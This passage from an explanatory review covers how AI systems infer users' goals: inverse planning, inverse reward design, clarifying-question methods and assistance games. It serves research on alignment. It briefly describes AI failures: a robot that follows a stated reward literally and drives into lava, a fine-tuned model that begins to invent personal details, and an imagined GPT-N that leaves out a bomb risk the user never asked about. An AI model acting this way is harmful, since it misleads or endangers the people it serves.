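Zhi-Xuan and colleagues at MIT tried to give a machine the same ability. They modeled human mistakes as errors in planning, rather than adding randomness to each action as the usual model does. They assumed that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, carry out that partial plan, and then plan again.

Their method, *sequential inverse plan search*, starts from a list of possible goals and simulates several planners for each. Each planner searches for a route to its goal, but stops after a random amount of searching and heads for the most promising point it has found. After every move the person makes, the method gives more weight to the planners that would have made that move and less to the others. A goal's probability is its planners' share of the total weight. Most inverse reinforcement learning has to solve the whole problem for every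 goal in advance, but this method doesn't, because its planners also plan as they go.

In one of the test tasks, a player moves through a maze to reach one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one run, the player wants the blue gem but uses the first key on a door that only brings the player closer to it, when the player should have collected two other keys first. The blue gem is now out of reach. A method that assumes people achieve their goals can't explain this. Sequential inverse plan search rules out the red gem as the goal when the player walks past its door, and identifies the blue gem as the goal when the player wastes the key.

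Eight people also guessed the player's goal in ten such runs, six of which were clumsy or failed. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with those from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the standard error model. In one run, the player turned back to fetch a different key. People inferred a new destination from this, but the standard model treated it as random wandering and kept favouring the wrong gem. This was only a small pilot, but it supports the idea that people expect one another to plan badly rather than to act at random.

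The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. They give the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the moves:

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential inverse plan search | Standard method | Standard method, shown the moves in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Words from blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
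| Attacks on computers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did no better than chance on two tasks because they have too many possible states for its calculation to finish. When the researchers gave it the moves in advance, so that it knew which states to examine, it overtook the new method on all four tasks, although the new method was ahead on three of them after a quarter of the moves. The full set of moves isn't available while the person is still acting. Much of the new method's advantage seems to come from needing less computation rather than from modeling human error more accurately. On moves by five volunteers, the new method ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of the maze problems and 73 percent of the block problems.

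In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the method's normative assumption is that people pursue what they want and make mistakes by not looking far enough ahead. That assumption suits mazes, but it doesn't fit the baker, who could plan a year of deliveries perfectly and still misunderstand a "fixed" price. The observer also had a list of every possible goal, and no one can list every speech the daughter might want for her father.

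### Assumptions learned from text

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues programmed their assumption by hand, but a language model learns many more such assumptions from what people write. Reviewers describe purchases they regret, people on forums tell questioners what they actually need, and writers of manuals warn about beginners' errors. When a user asks for a letter and misspells a word in her request, a chatbot doesn't conclude that she wants the misspelling in the letter, even though no one programmed that rule.

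This doesn't refute the theorem. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the AI knows what a person would do in every situation, which can include everything she would say about her own mistakes. To believe her, the AI needs another normative assumption, that people are usually right about such things. That assumption is sensible, and an AI may acquire it with little extra effort from training on human text and then on examples of helpful answers. The theorem is a strong objection to inferring goals from behavioural data alone, but a weak one to a system that has learned from so many human judgments about what counts as a mistake.

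The learned assumptions may not fit this particular user. Text is a good source of information about mistakes that people have noticed. If guides for small businesses warn about price adjustment clauses, a model that has read them may recognise the baker's misunderstanding before she does. It has less evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed, or where people disagree about whether something is a mistake. It may also wrongly correct something she did on purpose, such as leaving out the delivery dates.

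### Treating an instruction as evidence

Typing a request is also a choice, so an AI can apply the same reasoning to instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies it to a very explicit kind of instruction, the reward function that a designer writes for a robot. It proposes that the robot treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

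In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She imagines dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes across lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise because Alice never thought of it. A robot that takes the reward function literally drives straight into the lava.

The robot should instead ask which true goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote. The error model has the same form as before:

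P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true utility of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment)

A designer is therefore likely to write a reward function that works well in the environment she has in mind. Alice's environment had no lava, so a true goal that penalises lava fits her instruction exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot can learn a good deal about grass from her instruction, but if its prior allowed the value of a lava square to be anything from −10 to +10, that whole range is still possible.

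Knowing the range of possible values for lava isn't enough, because the average of −10 and +10 is zero, and a robot that maximises the average would still cross the lava. The robot therefore plans for the worst case. It samples reward functions that fit Alice's instruction and scores each square on a route by the lowest value any of them assigns to it.

They tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design ran into lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. This also held when the robot had no sensor for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. No human designers took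 part, and in some tests the authors drew the stated reward at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret ordinary speech. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The baker's request for "a firm letter" is similar. She chose the word while thinking of her earlier reminders to the mill, and "firm" identifies which kind of reminder she wants. A formal notice ending the contract would be firmer, but she never considered one, so her choice of word is no evidence that she wants it.

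This is a helpful way to interpret instructions from a non-expert, who usually hasn't considered most of what the AI could do. But a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that follow-up questions would be the better remedy. The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind. Alice's robot has the training maps, but an AI that gets a two-line request has to guess what the user was picturing.

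*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that a designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The system then treats them all as evidence about one true goal. The paper reports that this is less work for designers and gives better results. The baker could similarly describe the letter she would want if grain prices doubled, and the one she would want if the mill delivered late.

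The main weakness is how the method models the designer's errors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the assumption that the designer implicitly knows her true reward function and picks a stated one that leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. She may overlook lava, but she must be roughly right about dirt and grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model covers independent errors but not systematic ones.

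### When the user is wrong about what the AI can do

Inverse reward design looks for a single true reward function that suits both the situation the supervisor imagined and the real one. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which no such function exists. A robot can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed them up, so any reward function that looks right to her makes the robot press the unsafe switch.

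The example depends on rewards being attached to actions. The robot can't act in either end state, so she can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, one reward function would suit both situations, and the robot would press the right switch despite her false beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly conclude that the robot should try to infer the outcome she expects and then find its own way to reach it, because that outcome still makes sense when her beliefs are false.

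*Goal Alignment* (2024) describes a way to infer a fallible human's goal from what they say and do. It builds on *human-aware* planning, a field that models what people believe about a machine. Suppose a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest way uses some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but she wants the good ones. She doesn't say this, but she tells the robot how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves, and brew them. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

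The robot can't carry out her plan, but it can work out how the plan would end if her beliefs were true. There would be tea, made with good leaves, and the robot would have used a ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that everything she wants is in that imagined result. So her true goal includes at least what she asked for and at most everything in the result. If the robot can achieve the whole result another way, it does so without asking her anything. Otherwise it has to find out which parts matter to her.

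Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't work, because people leave out what they can't imagine being otherwise. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water. The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time, such as whether she cares about the ladder. To decide what to ask first, it estimates how likely each fact is to be part of her goal:

P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of her plan − cost of the cheapest plan, by her beliefs, for the stated goal plus that fact|)

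Her plan is longer than tea alone requires. If wanting good leaves would explain the extra steps, it becomes likely that she wants them. The robot combines this probability with a rough estimate of how much her answer to a question about the leaves would help settle whether it can meet her goal. It stops asking once it has a plan that covers everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or once she confirms something it can't deliver. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions.

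Another test of the method used 25 standard planning problems, with one condition removed from each goal. The simulated user had false beliefs, created by deleting some of the requirements and side effects of actions. A program then answered the questions correctly every time.

| Planning domain | Questions needed to ask about everything | Average number asked in the five problems |
|---|---|---|
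| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | None in four problems, 14.1 in the other |
| Elevators | 24–25 | None in three, 6.7 and 14 in the others |
| Logistics | 12–13 | None in two, 9.8–10.8 in the others |
| Rover | 42–69 | None in four, 29.3 in the other |

The method needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems, because it could deliver everything the user had imagined. In the other 12, it usually asked many. The worst case took an average of 29 questions to deal with one missing condition, which few real users would put up with. The study involved no real people, so the results don't show whether users could answer such questions correctly.

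*Expectation Alignment* applies the same idea to reward functions. The robot works out what the best behaviour would be if the user's beliefs were true. She may want it to reach the states that this behaviour always visits and avoid those it never visits. The robot then looks for behaviour that meets all of these possible expectations in the real environment, and asks her only about those that prevent it from finding any. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated the user's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six. That version couldn't ask questions and left out the original's inference step, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

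Both methods start with an accurate model of what the user believes about the AI. This is their most demanding requirement, because it removes the ambiguity that caused the trouble with the two programs. A user who picks B may want clarity, or she may want speed and think that B is faster. The AI can't tell which from her choice alone, just as behaviour alone couldn't separate goals from errors in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. But the AI could ask her which program she thinks is faster. If she says B, her choice becomes evidence that she wants speed, with the same probability of 0.88, and the AI can tell her that A is faster.

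## Asking the human questions

The photo user could say in a few seconds which of the two programs she thinks is faster. But an AI that asked about everything it was unsure of would soon tire her, so it has to work out which answers are worth her time. The standard measure in decision theory is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. The idea goes back at least to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

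### What an answer is worth

Suppose the AI is about to write the daughter's retirement speech and could first ask her a question *q*. The value of asking is

V(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × max E[*u*(*a*) | *y*] − max E[*u*(*a*)]

Here *y* stands for each answer she might give, *a* for each speech the AI might write, and E for an expected value. The part before the minus sign is the expected value of the best speech the AI can write after hearing her answer. The part after it is the expected value of the best speech the AI can write now.

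Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants a funny speech and a 0.3 probability that she wants a solemn one. The right kind of speech is worth 1 to her. The wrong kind is worth 0.2, because she could still use a few facts and dates from it. If the AI writes a funny speech without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. Asking first raises the expected value to 1, so her answer is worth 0.24.

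The AI also doesn't know whether the speech should say "Dad" or "my father". It considers both equally likely, and a wrong choice would lose only 0.05, since she can change the words as she reads. If it guesses, it loses 0.025 on average, so her answer is worth only 0.025.

| Question | AI's odds | Cost of a mistake | Uncertainty resolved | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny or solemn? | 70 to 30 | 0.8 | 0.88 bits | 0.24 |
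| "Dad" or "my father"? | 50 to 50 | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.025 |

The question about "Dad" resolves more uncertainty, but its answer is worth only about a tenth as much.

Questions also take up the user's time. Under the rule in *Value of Information* (2026), the AI subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question and asks the one with the highest result. It updates its probabilities after each reply and starts the task once no question is worth more than the penalty. If the penalty for trying the daughter's patience is 0.05 per question, the AI should ask about the tone but choose between "Dad" and "my father" itself. If it were already more than about 94 percent sure of the tone, it shouldn't ask about that either.

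A common alternative is to keep asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most until uncertainty falls below a threshold. An assistant built that way would ask the daughter about "Dad" first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model instead reasons about what an answer would be worth before deciding whether to ask. When users could easily correct the result afterwards, this method accounted for the fact that asking wasn't always efficient. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

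Overconfidence may be part of the reason. If a model has reasoned its way to 99 percent confidence that the daughter wants a funny speech, it will calculate that her answer is worth only 0.008, and it won't ask. The calculation also requires the model to know how much she would mind each mistake, which is part of the goal it is trying to learn. I made the question about "Dad" trivial by setting the loss from a mistake at 0.05, but it wouldn't be trivial if her father hated the word.

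A question can also be worth asking because its answer shows whether to ask another. Knowing whether the guests remember the year the firm nearly went under may not change the speech by itself. But if they do remember, it is worth asking how her father feels about that year.

### Interviews by a language model

For a long time, people mostly told machine-learning systems what they wanted by labelling examples. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people instead, a method they call *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. The method uses only a prompt that tells the model to ask something informative and easy to answer, and doesn't calculate the value of each question.

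The researchers chose three tasks on which people differ. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or made up cases for the person to judge, such as an odd email address. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted, and in the article task, some labelled existing examples instead. The study had 388 participants, and each interview took five minutes. Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to their verdicts.

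The interviews beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every task, though the difference on the bread task could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The researchers also checked whether the questioning had shifted people's judgments and saw no sign of it.

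The email task is the closest to the baker's situation, because many people have never thought about what makes an address valid. The participants' own paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. That may have been noise, but some people had written down rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. Only the made-up cases gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. This is some evidence for showing people examples in technical matters, though the final test also consisted of example addresses, which gave that method an advantage.

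Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. GPT-4 imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses but poorly on the ethics of stealing bread, and they concluded that such characters couldn't yet stand in for real people. Much of the later work relies on simulated users anyway.

### Training a model to ask

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ask better questions, using two other models. GPT-4, the *oracle*, sees a request, such as one for a pasta recipe, together with a description of an invented person, and writes an ideal reply for that person. Another model plays the person. The model being trained, the *questioner*, sees only the request and has to learn about the person by asking questions.

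For each request and person, the questioner holds ten conversations of up to three questions each. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the oracle's reply most probable according to the original model, before any fine-tuning. They fine-tune the questioner on the conversations they kept and repeat the process. After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original's on 72 percent of tasks.

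Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers included the model's own replies in the training data. When they used the oracle's replies instead, the model began to make things up. This is likely because the oracle had access to personal details that never came up in the conversation, so the model learned to include such details without asking about them.

This reward measures how much information a conversation provides, not how much that information matters. A conversation that makes the oracle's reply eight times as probable provides three bits, whether they concern a nut allergy or the order of the ingredients. Some of the improvement was also not specific to the individual, because conversations with the wrong person made the oracle's reply more probable too, though much less so. The oracle's reply is also only GPT-4's idea of what an invented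 person would want.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because their training data usually comes from people comparing single replies. Suppose three raters ask who won the football final, two meaning soccer and one American football. They will tend to prefer the soccer result to a clarifying question, because the result satisfies two of them immediately and the question satisfies nobody yet. But if each rater could answer the question and see the model's next reply, the question might satisfy all three.

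Zhang and colleagues therefore judged each opening reply by how the conversation turned out, using simulated users who each had one interpretation in mind. When a question and a direct answer did equally well, they preferred the answer, to discourage needless questions. They tested the method on three fairly small models, using factual questions drawn from real Google searches. Compared with training on single replies, it improved F1 by 4 to 5 percent. F1 combines the share of expected answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are right. The gain is modest, and users can easily clarify a factual question, since anyone who asks about football knows which game they mean.

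### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-information formula to requests for pictures. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the AI could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

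To train a model they needed requests with known gaps, so they made the gaps themselves.

1. They took very detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a check for each one, such as "Is the car red?"
2. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request.
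3. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, asked as many questions as there were hidden details, without knowing that number in advance. A simulated user with the full description answered each question and volunteered nothing.
4. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture. Another model checked which hidden details it contained, and the share recovered was the reward.

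Each round of training used 8 requests, with 32 conversations about each. The researchers compared each conversation's reward with the average for its request, then adjusted the assistant to make above-average conversations more likely and below-average ones less likely. If a request mentions a beach, nearly every attempt will include the sea, so guessing the sea gives no advantage. The assistant gains mainly by asking questions that reveal details most of its other attempts missed.

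On 78 new requests, with a simulated user who answered everything, the assistant recovered these shares of the hidden details:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The training improved the model's questions, not its guesses. Asking questions raised the untrained model's score by about 13 percentage points and the trained model's by about 65.

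Some of that gain came from longer questions, which were 22 to 37 words longer after training and drew longer answers. Adjusting for the number of questions and for the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions reduced the advantage of training to between 6 and 17 points. The adjustment may be too strict, because a description that includes more of the hidden details will naturally be longer.

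The trained model was less good at knowing when to stop asking. When it could decide how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the version trained only with patient users.

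In training, the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so it misses much of the difference between how valuable information is and how many bits it contains. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model estimated those weights, rather than someone who wanted the picture.

The team then ran a study with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator produced a picture from the assistant's final description. Everyone did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

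| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first request alone. The gain nearly doubled, but it is still small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether people liked the result better. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote 37 percent more words, so the work may not have felt easier.

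Questions helped even though the participants could see the photograph the whole time. They knew exactly what they wanted and still left things out. The daughter has no finished speech to look at, so if the AI asks how long hers should be, she may have to decide on the spot, and the question may change what she wants.

Developers could build training data for speeches the same way, by hiding parts of finished ones. But the simulated user would treat everything in the finished speech as something the person wanted. If the speech happened to mention the father's first car, the model would earn a reward for asking about cars.

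### Questions before a long piece of work

Questions are more valuable when the AI will work for a long time before the user sees anything. A *deep research* agent may read web pages for half an hour before writing a report. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question the user before such an agent starts. In their example, a product manager asks for a report on deep research agents but cares only about commercial products. An agent that doesn't ask could easily write about academic designs.

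The hidden wishes in their training data came from two sources. They removed explicit requirements from the tasks in an existing benchmark, much as the picture researchers had hidden details. They also went through the reports' marking criteria and picked out those that depend on the user's preferences, which searching could not settle. They arranged the resulting questions in a graph because some make sense only after the user has answered others. They produced 2,347 turns of conversation from 50 tasks.

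A first version of the model was trained on these written conversations, with higher rewards for questions that came close to a wish the user hadn't yet revealed. This version then talked to a simulated user, and the final version was trained on both the written and the simulated conversations, with deductions for repetition and irrelevance. Part of the reward was for format, and a message containing more than two questions received none of that part.

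With up to nine turns, 36 percent of the final model's questions matched a hidden wish, and together they uncovered 27 percent of the wishes. For the clarifying step built into OpenAI's research agent, the figures were 11 and 7 percent. (The paper defines the two measures the other way round, but its discussion of longer conversations fits this reading.) After three turns, the model had uncovered 14 percent of the wishes. With twelve turns instead of nine, it uncovered few more, and the reports got slightly worse.

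The reports improved with all four research agents the team tried. For example, the overall score for Google's agent rose from 39.4 to 45.3. But many of the hidden wishes came from the marking criteria, so a good question could get the simulated user to reveal what the report would be marked on. A cleaner test used a different benchmark, which pairs tasks with profiles of real users. There the personalisation score for Alibaba's Qwen agent rose from 5.73 to 6.17, a smaller relative gain. The agent's own clarifying questions lowered that score to 4.59, so asking poor questions can make a report less personalised than asking none.

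Luo and colleagues also report that more capable research agents benefit more from clarification. Their main table gives only mixed support for this, since OpenAI's agent gained the most despite scoring lowest without questions.

### How often assistants ask

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ask questions about everyday requests. They took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information step by step. For instance, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications ended up as "Help me work on this article".

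On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. Four open models asked less than 4 percent of the time. The researchers then tried to change the behaviour of one of these, Qwen3.5-27B:

| | Asked about the vaguest requests | Asked about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
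| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions far more often, but almost regardless of whether any information was missing. Only training taught it to distinguish cases where information was missing from cases where it wasn't.

The training method represents a conversation by what the user has revealed so far. At each point, a stronger model that can see the hidden information proposes several questions. The method scores each question on how much new information it brings immediately and how well the conversations that follow turn out, with a penalty for their length. The model in training learns to prefer questions with higher scores. A question can therefore score well by leading to a better one. When the researchers removed the part of the score based on later conversation, the final answers covered less of what the user wanted.

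A low rate of asking isn't necessarily a fault. If someone can read a draft in ten seconds and say what is wrong with it, an immediate draft may serve them better than a question. Coding agents, which can do a lot of work on a wrong assumption, have their own benchmarks. The improvement from training is probably an upper limit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because their simulated user always cooperates. Real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

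### Questions a non-expert can answer

In most of these experiments, whoever answered the questions already knew the answers. The simulated users had them in their prompts, and the participants in the picture study could look at the photograph. But the baker might not know whether she needs a price adjustment clause, so asking her may not settle it.

Answers lose value quickly as they become less reliable. Suppose two possible clauses have the same numbers as the funny and solemn speeches, so that the AI can expect 0.76 without asking and a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.24. If the baker names the right clause nine times in ten, the AI can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92, by following her, so her answer is worth 0.16. If she is right only seven times in ten, the AI can expect 0.76, the same as without asking. Her answer is then worth nothing, and an AI that trusts it completely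 has wasted her time and may become more confident in the wrong clause.

It would be better to ask her about things she knows:

| Technical question | Question she can answer | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Should the flour price follow a grain index? | If grain doubled in price next winter, could you afford to pay more for flour? | A consequence |
| Do you want a cap on increases? | Here are two sets of bills for the same year. Which would you rather have paid? | An example |
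| Should the mill bear the price risk? | Would you pay 3 percent more for every delivery if the price could never rise? | A trade-off |

She knows what she charges the cafés and how much money the bakery has in the bank, and the AI can turn her answers into clauses. This division of labour makes sense, but there is little direct evidence for it. The email experiment supports using examples. In the picture study, an automated comparison of the conversations suggested that people hedged and speculated less when they answered the trained model, which asked fewer yes-or-no questions. Neither experiment compared questions about consequences with questions about technical means.

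How well such questions work also depends on the AI's expertise. If it predicts the bills wrongly or asks only about ordinary years, the baker may answer every question accurately and end up with the clause that ruins her.

### When the human doesn't know what to ask

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a user who asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to GPT-3, to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, and the user shares the plans online without asking the most important question, which is whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and GPT-N would have said so if asked. By the time anyone notices, nobody can take the plans back.

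Asking about the user's preferences would hardly have helped. Almost nobody wants strangers to be able to build bombs in their garages, so the answer has almost no value under the value-of-information formula. The user lacked information that GPT-N needed to volunteer. The baker's case is similar if the AI knows that a "fixed" price can come with an adjustment clause and she doesn't. The AI should tell her that such clauses exist before it asks which one she wants.

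The essay concludes that a system isn't safe if it relies on people to ask the right questions. In the comments, its author adds that designers have to get a safeguard right only once, while users would have to remember the right question every time. One reader replied that accidents have probably become rarer over the centuries as people learned how they happen, and saw no reason this couldn't continue with AI. That argument is more convincing for frequent, minor accidents than for plans that nobody can withdraw. Another reader thought the story was about dangerous technology falling into too many hands. That is a fair objection to the bomb example, since a well-informed user might publish the plans anyway, but it doesn't apply to the baker, who would turn the clause down.

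A third commenter proposed that an AI should go ahead only when it believes the user both wants something and understands what it would lead to. In the fusion case, it would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved the consequences for society. The commenter offered no experiment to support this, and none of the studies above compared people who had the options explained first with people who didn't.

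Such an experiment seems worthwhile. If an explanation raised the baker's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, the value of her answer would rise from zero to 0.16, which could justify a few minutes of reading. But a contract has more consequences than she would want to hear about, so the AI would have to choose the ones most likely to change her decision. Researchers would also have to measure more than her confidence afterwards, because a clear explanation that left out the cafés could make her more confident in the wrong clause.

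## Acting while still unsure of the goal

Even if it asks good questions, an AI will usually have to start on the baker's contract before it knows exactly what she wants. Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI share one utility function that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and many researchers still call the model by the paper's title.

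### Two players and one goal

In the paper, the players are a human and a robot. The human's goal, θ (theta), is first drawn at random from a set of possible goals. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how probable each goal was. In every round, both see the state of the world, choose their actions, and see what the other did. The reward for the round is the same for both and depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

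In an assistance game, the robot serves the human's goal without adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that watches people in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. The robot should then try to get coffee for them, but if it had adopted their goal, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together give the highest expected total reward. It is the best the two could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned her goal. Real players don't agree on a plan beforehand, so in the paper, finding the best pair is only part of the problem. For example, the baker and her AI could use either "firm" or "frank" as a code for a letter that mentions the other mill. Both would work equally well, but neither player can know which code the other has in mind.

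### Teaching as part of the task

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans. In an assistance game, she benefits when the robot learns, so she may accept a slightly worse result now to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out for a human who wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

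| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the better choice if she ignores the robot, but the robot would infer from it that she strongly prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

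The researchers also tested teaching in a simulated grid world. One program, playing the human, went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Another chose informative routes, which in one example meant visiting both valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the informative routes.

That second program had information about how the robot learned and the value of every square. The baker doesn't know how an AI will interpret an example or which clauses would make good examples, but she can still teach it about her business, for instance by showing it last year's bills and saying which months worried her.

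### Hedging between two goals

The AI can also choose actions that are acceptable under several goals. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the baker wants the lowest average price for flour and a 40 percent chance that she wants a predictable price. A price that follows the grain market is worth 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second. A fixed price is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

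If the AI commits to the likelier goal, the expected value is 0.6. A capped market price is worth 0.7 under either goal, so the AI should write that instead. If it were 90 percent sure of the first goal, it should commit, because the expected value would be 0.9. The two options have the same expected value at 70 percent.

This changes if the baker can send the draft back. Suppose a correction costs her 0.1 in time and trouble, after which the AI writes the contract she wants:

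| How often she corrects a draft that doesn't suit her | Commit at 60% | Capped price | Commit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.945 |
| Always | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If the person always notices a wrong draft, the AI should commit to its best guess about the goal even when it is only 60 percent confident, because the first draft will probably need no correction. Hedging is more useful with a non-expert, who may not notice that a draft is wrong.

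The capped draft may also prompt more corrections, because it states the highest price she could have to pay, which she can compare with what the cafés pay her. If she always responds to the cap but notices a wrong market price only half the time, the capped draft leads 0.90 to 0.78.

Asking her first would also be worth 0.90 if asking reduced the value by as much as a correction and she answered reliably. The value-of-information formula gives the value of her answer, while an assistance game compares asking, hedging and committing as moves in the same game. Sometimes there is no good hedge. For example, a speech that is half funny and half solemn may be worth much less than 0.7 to anyone.

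### Helping to build an unknown house

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny environments, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take about 1,300 bits of information, but the assistant can guess a good deal of the plan because houses share features such as walls and roofs.

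The space is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players earn a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one for each mistake. Decorations require a lot of knowledge of the plan, but some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little, so the assistant can start on them while it learns.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes moves more likely if they led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but built almost nothing without it. They think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's moves and because even a sensible guess about a block can be wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks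 were wrong, so it learned not to work on the house.

PPO had to learn what the human wanted and how to act on it from the same noisy score. AssistanceZero separates the two:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. It also suggests moves and estimates how much reward is still to come.
2. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, tries out sequences of moves. It draws the human's moves from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the houses the network thinks possible.
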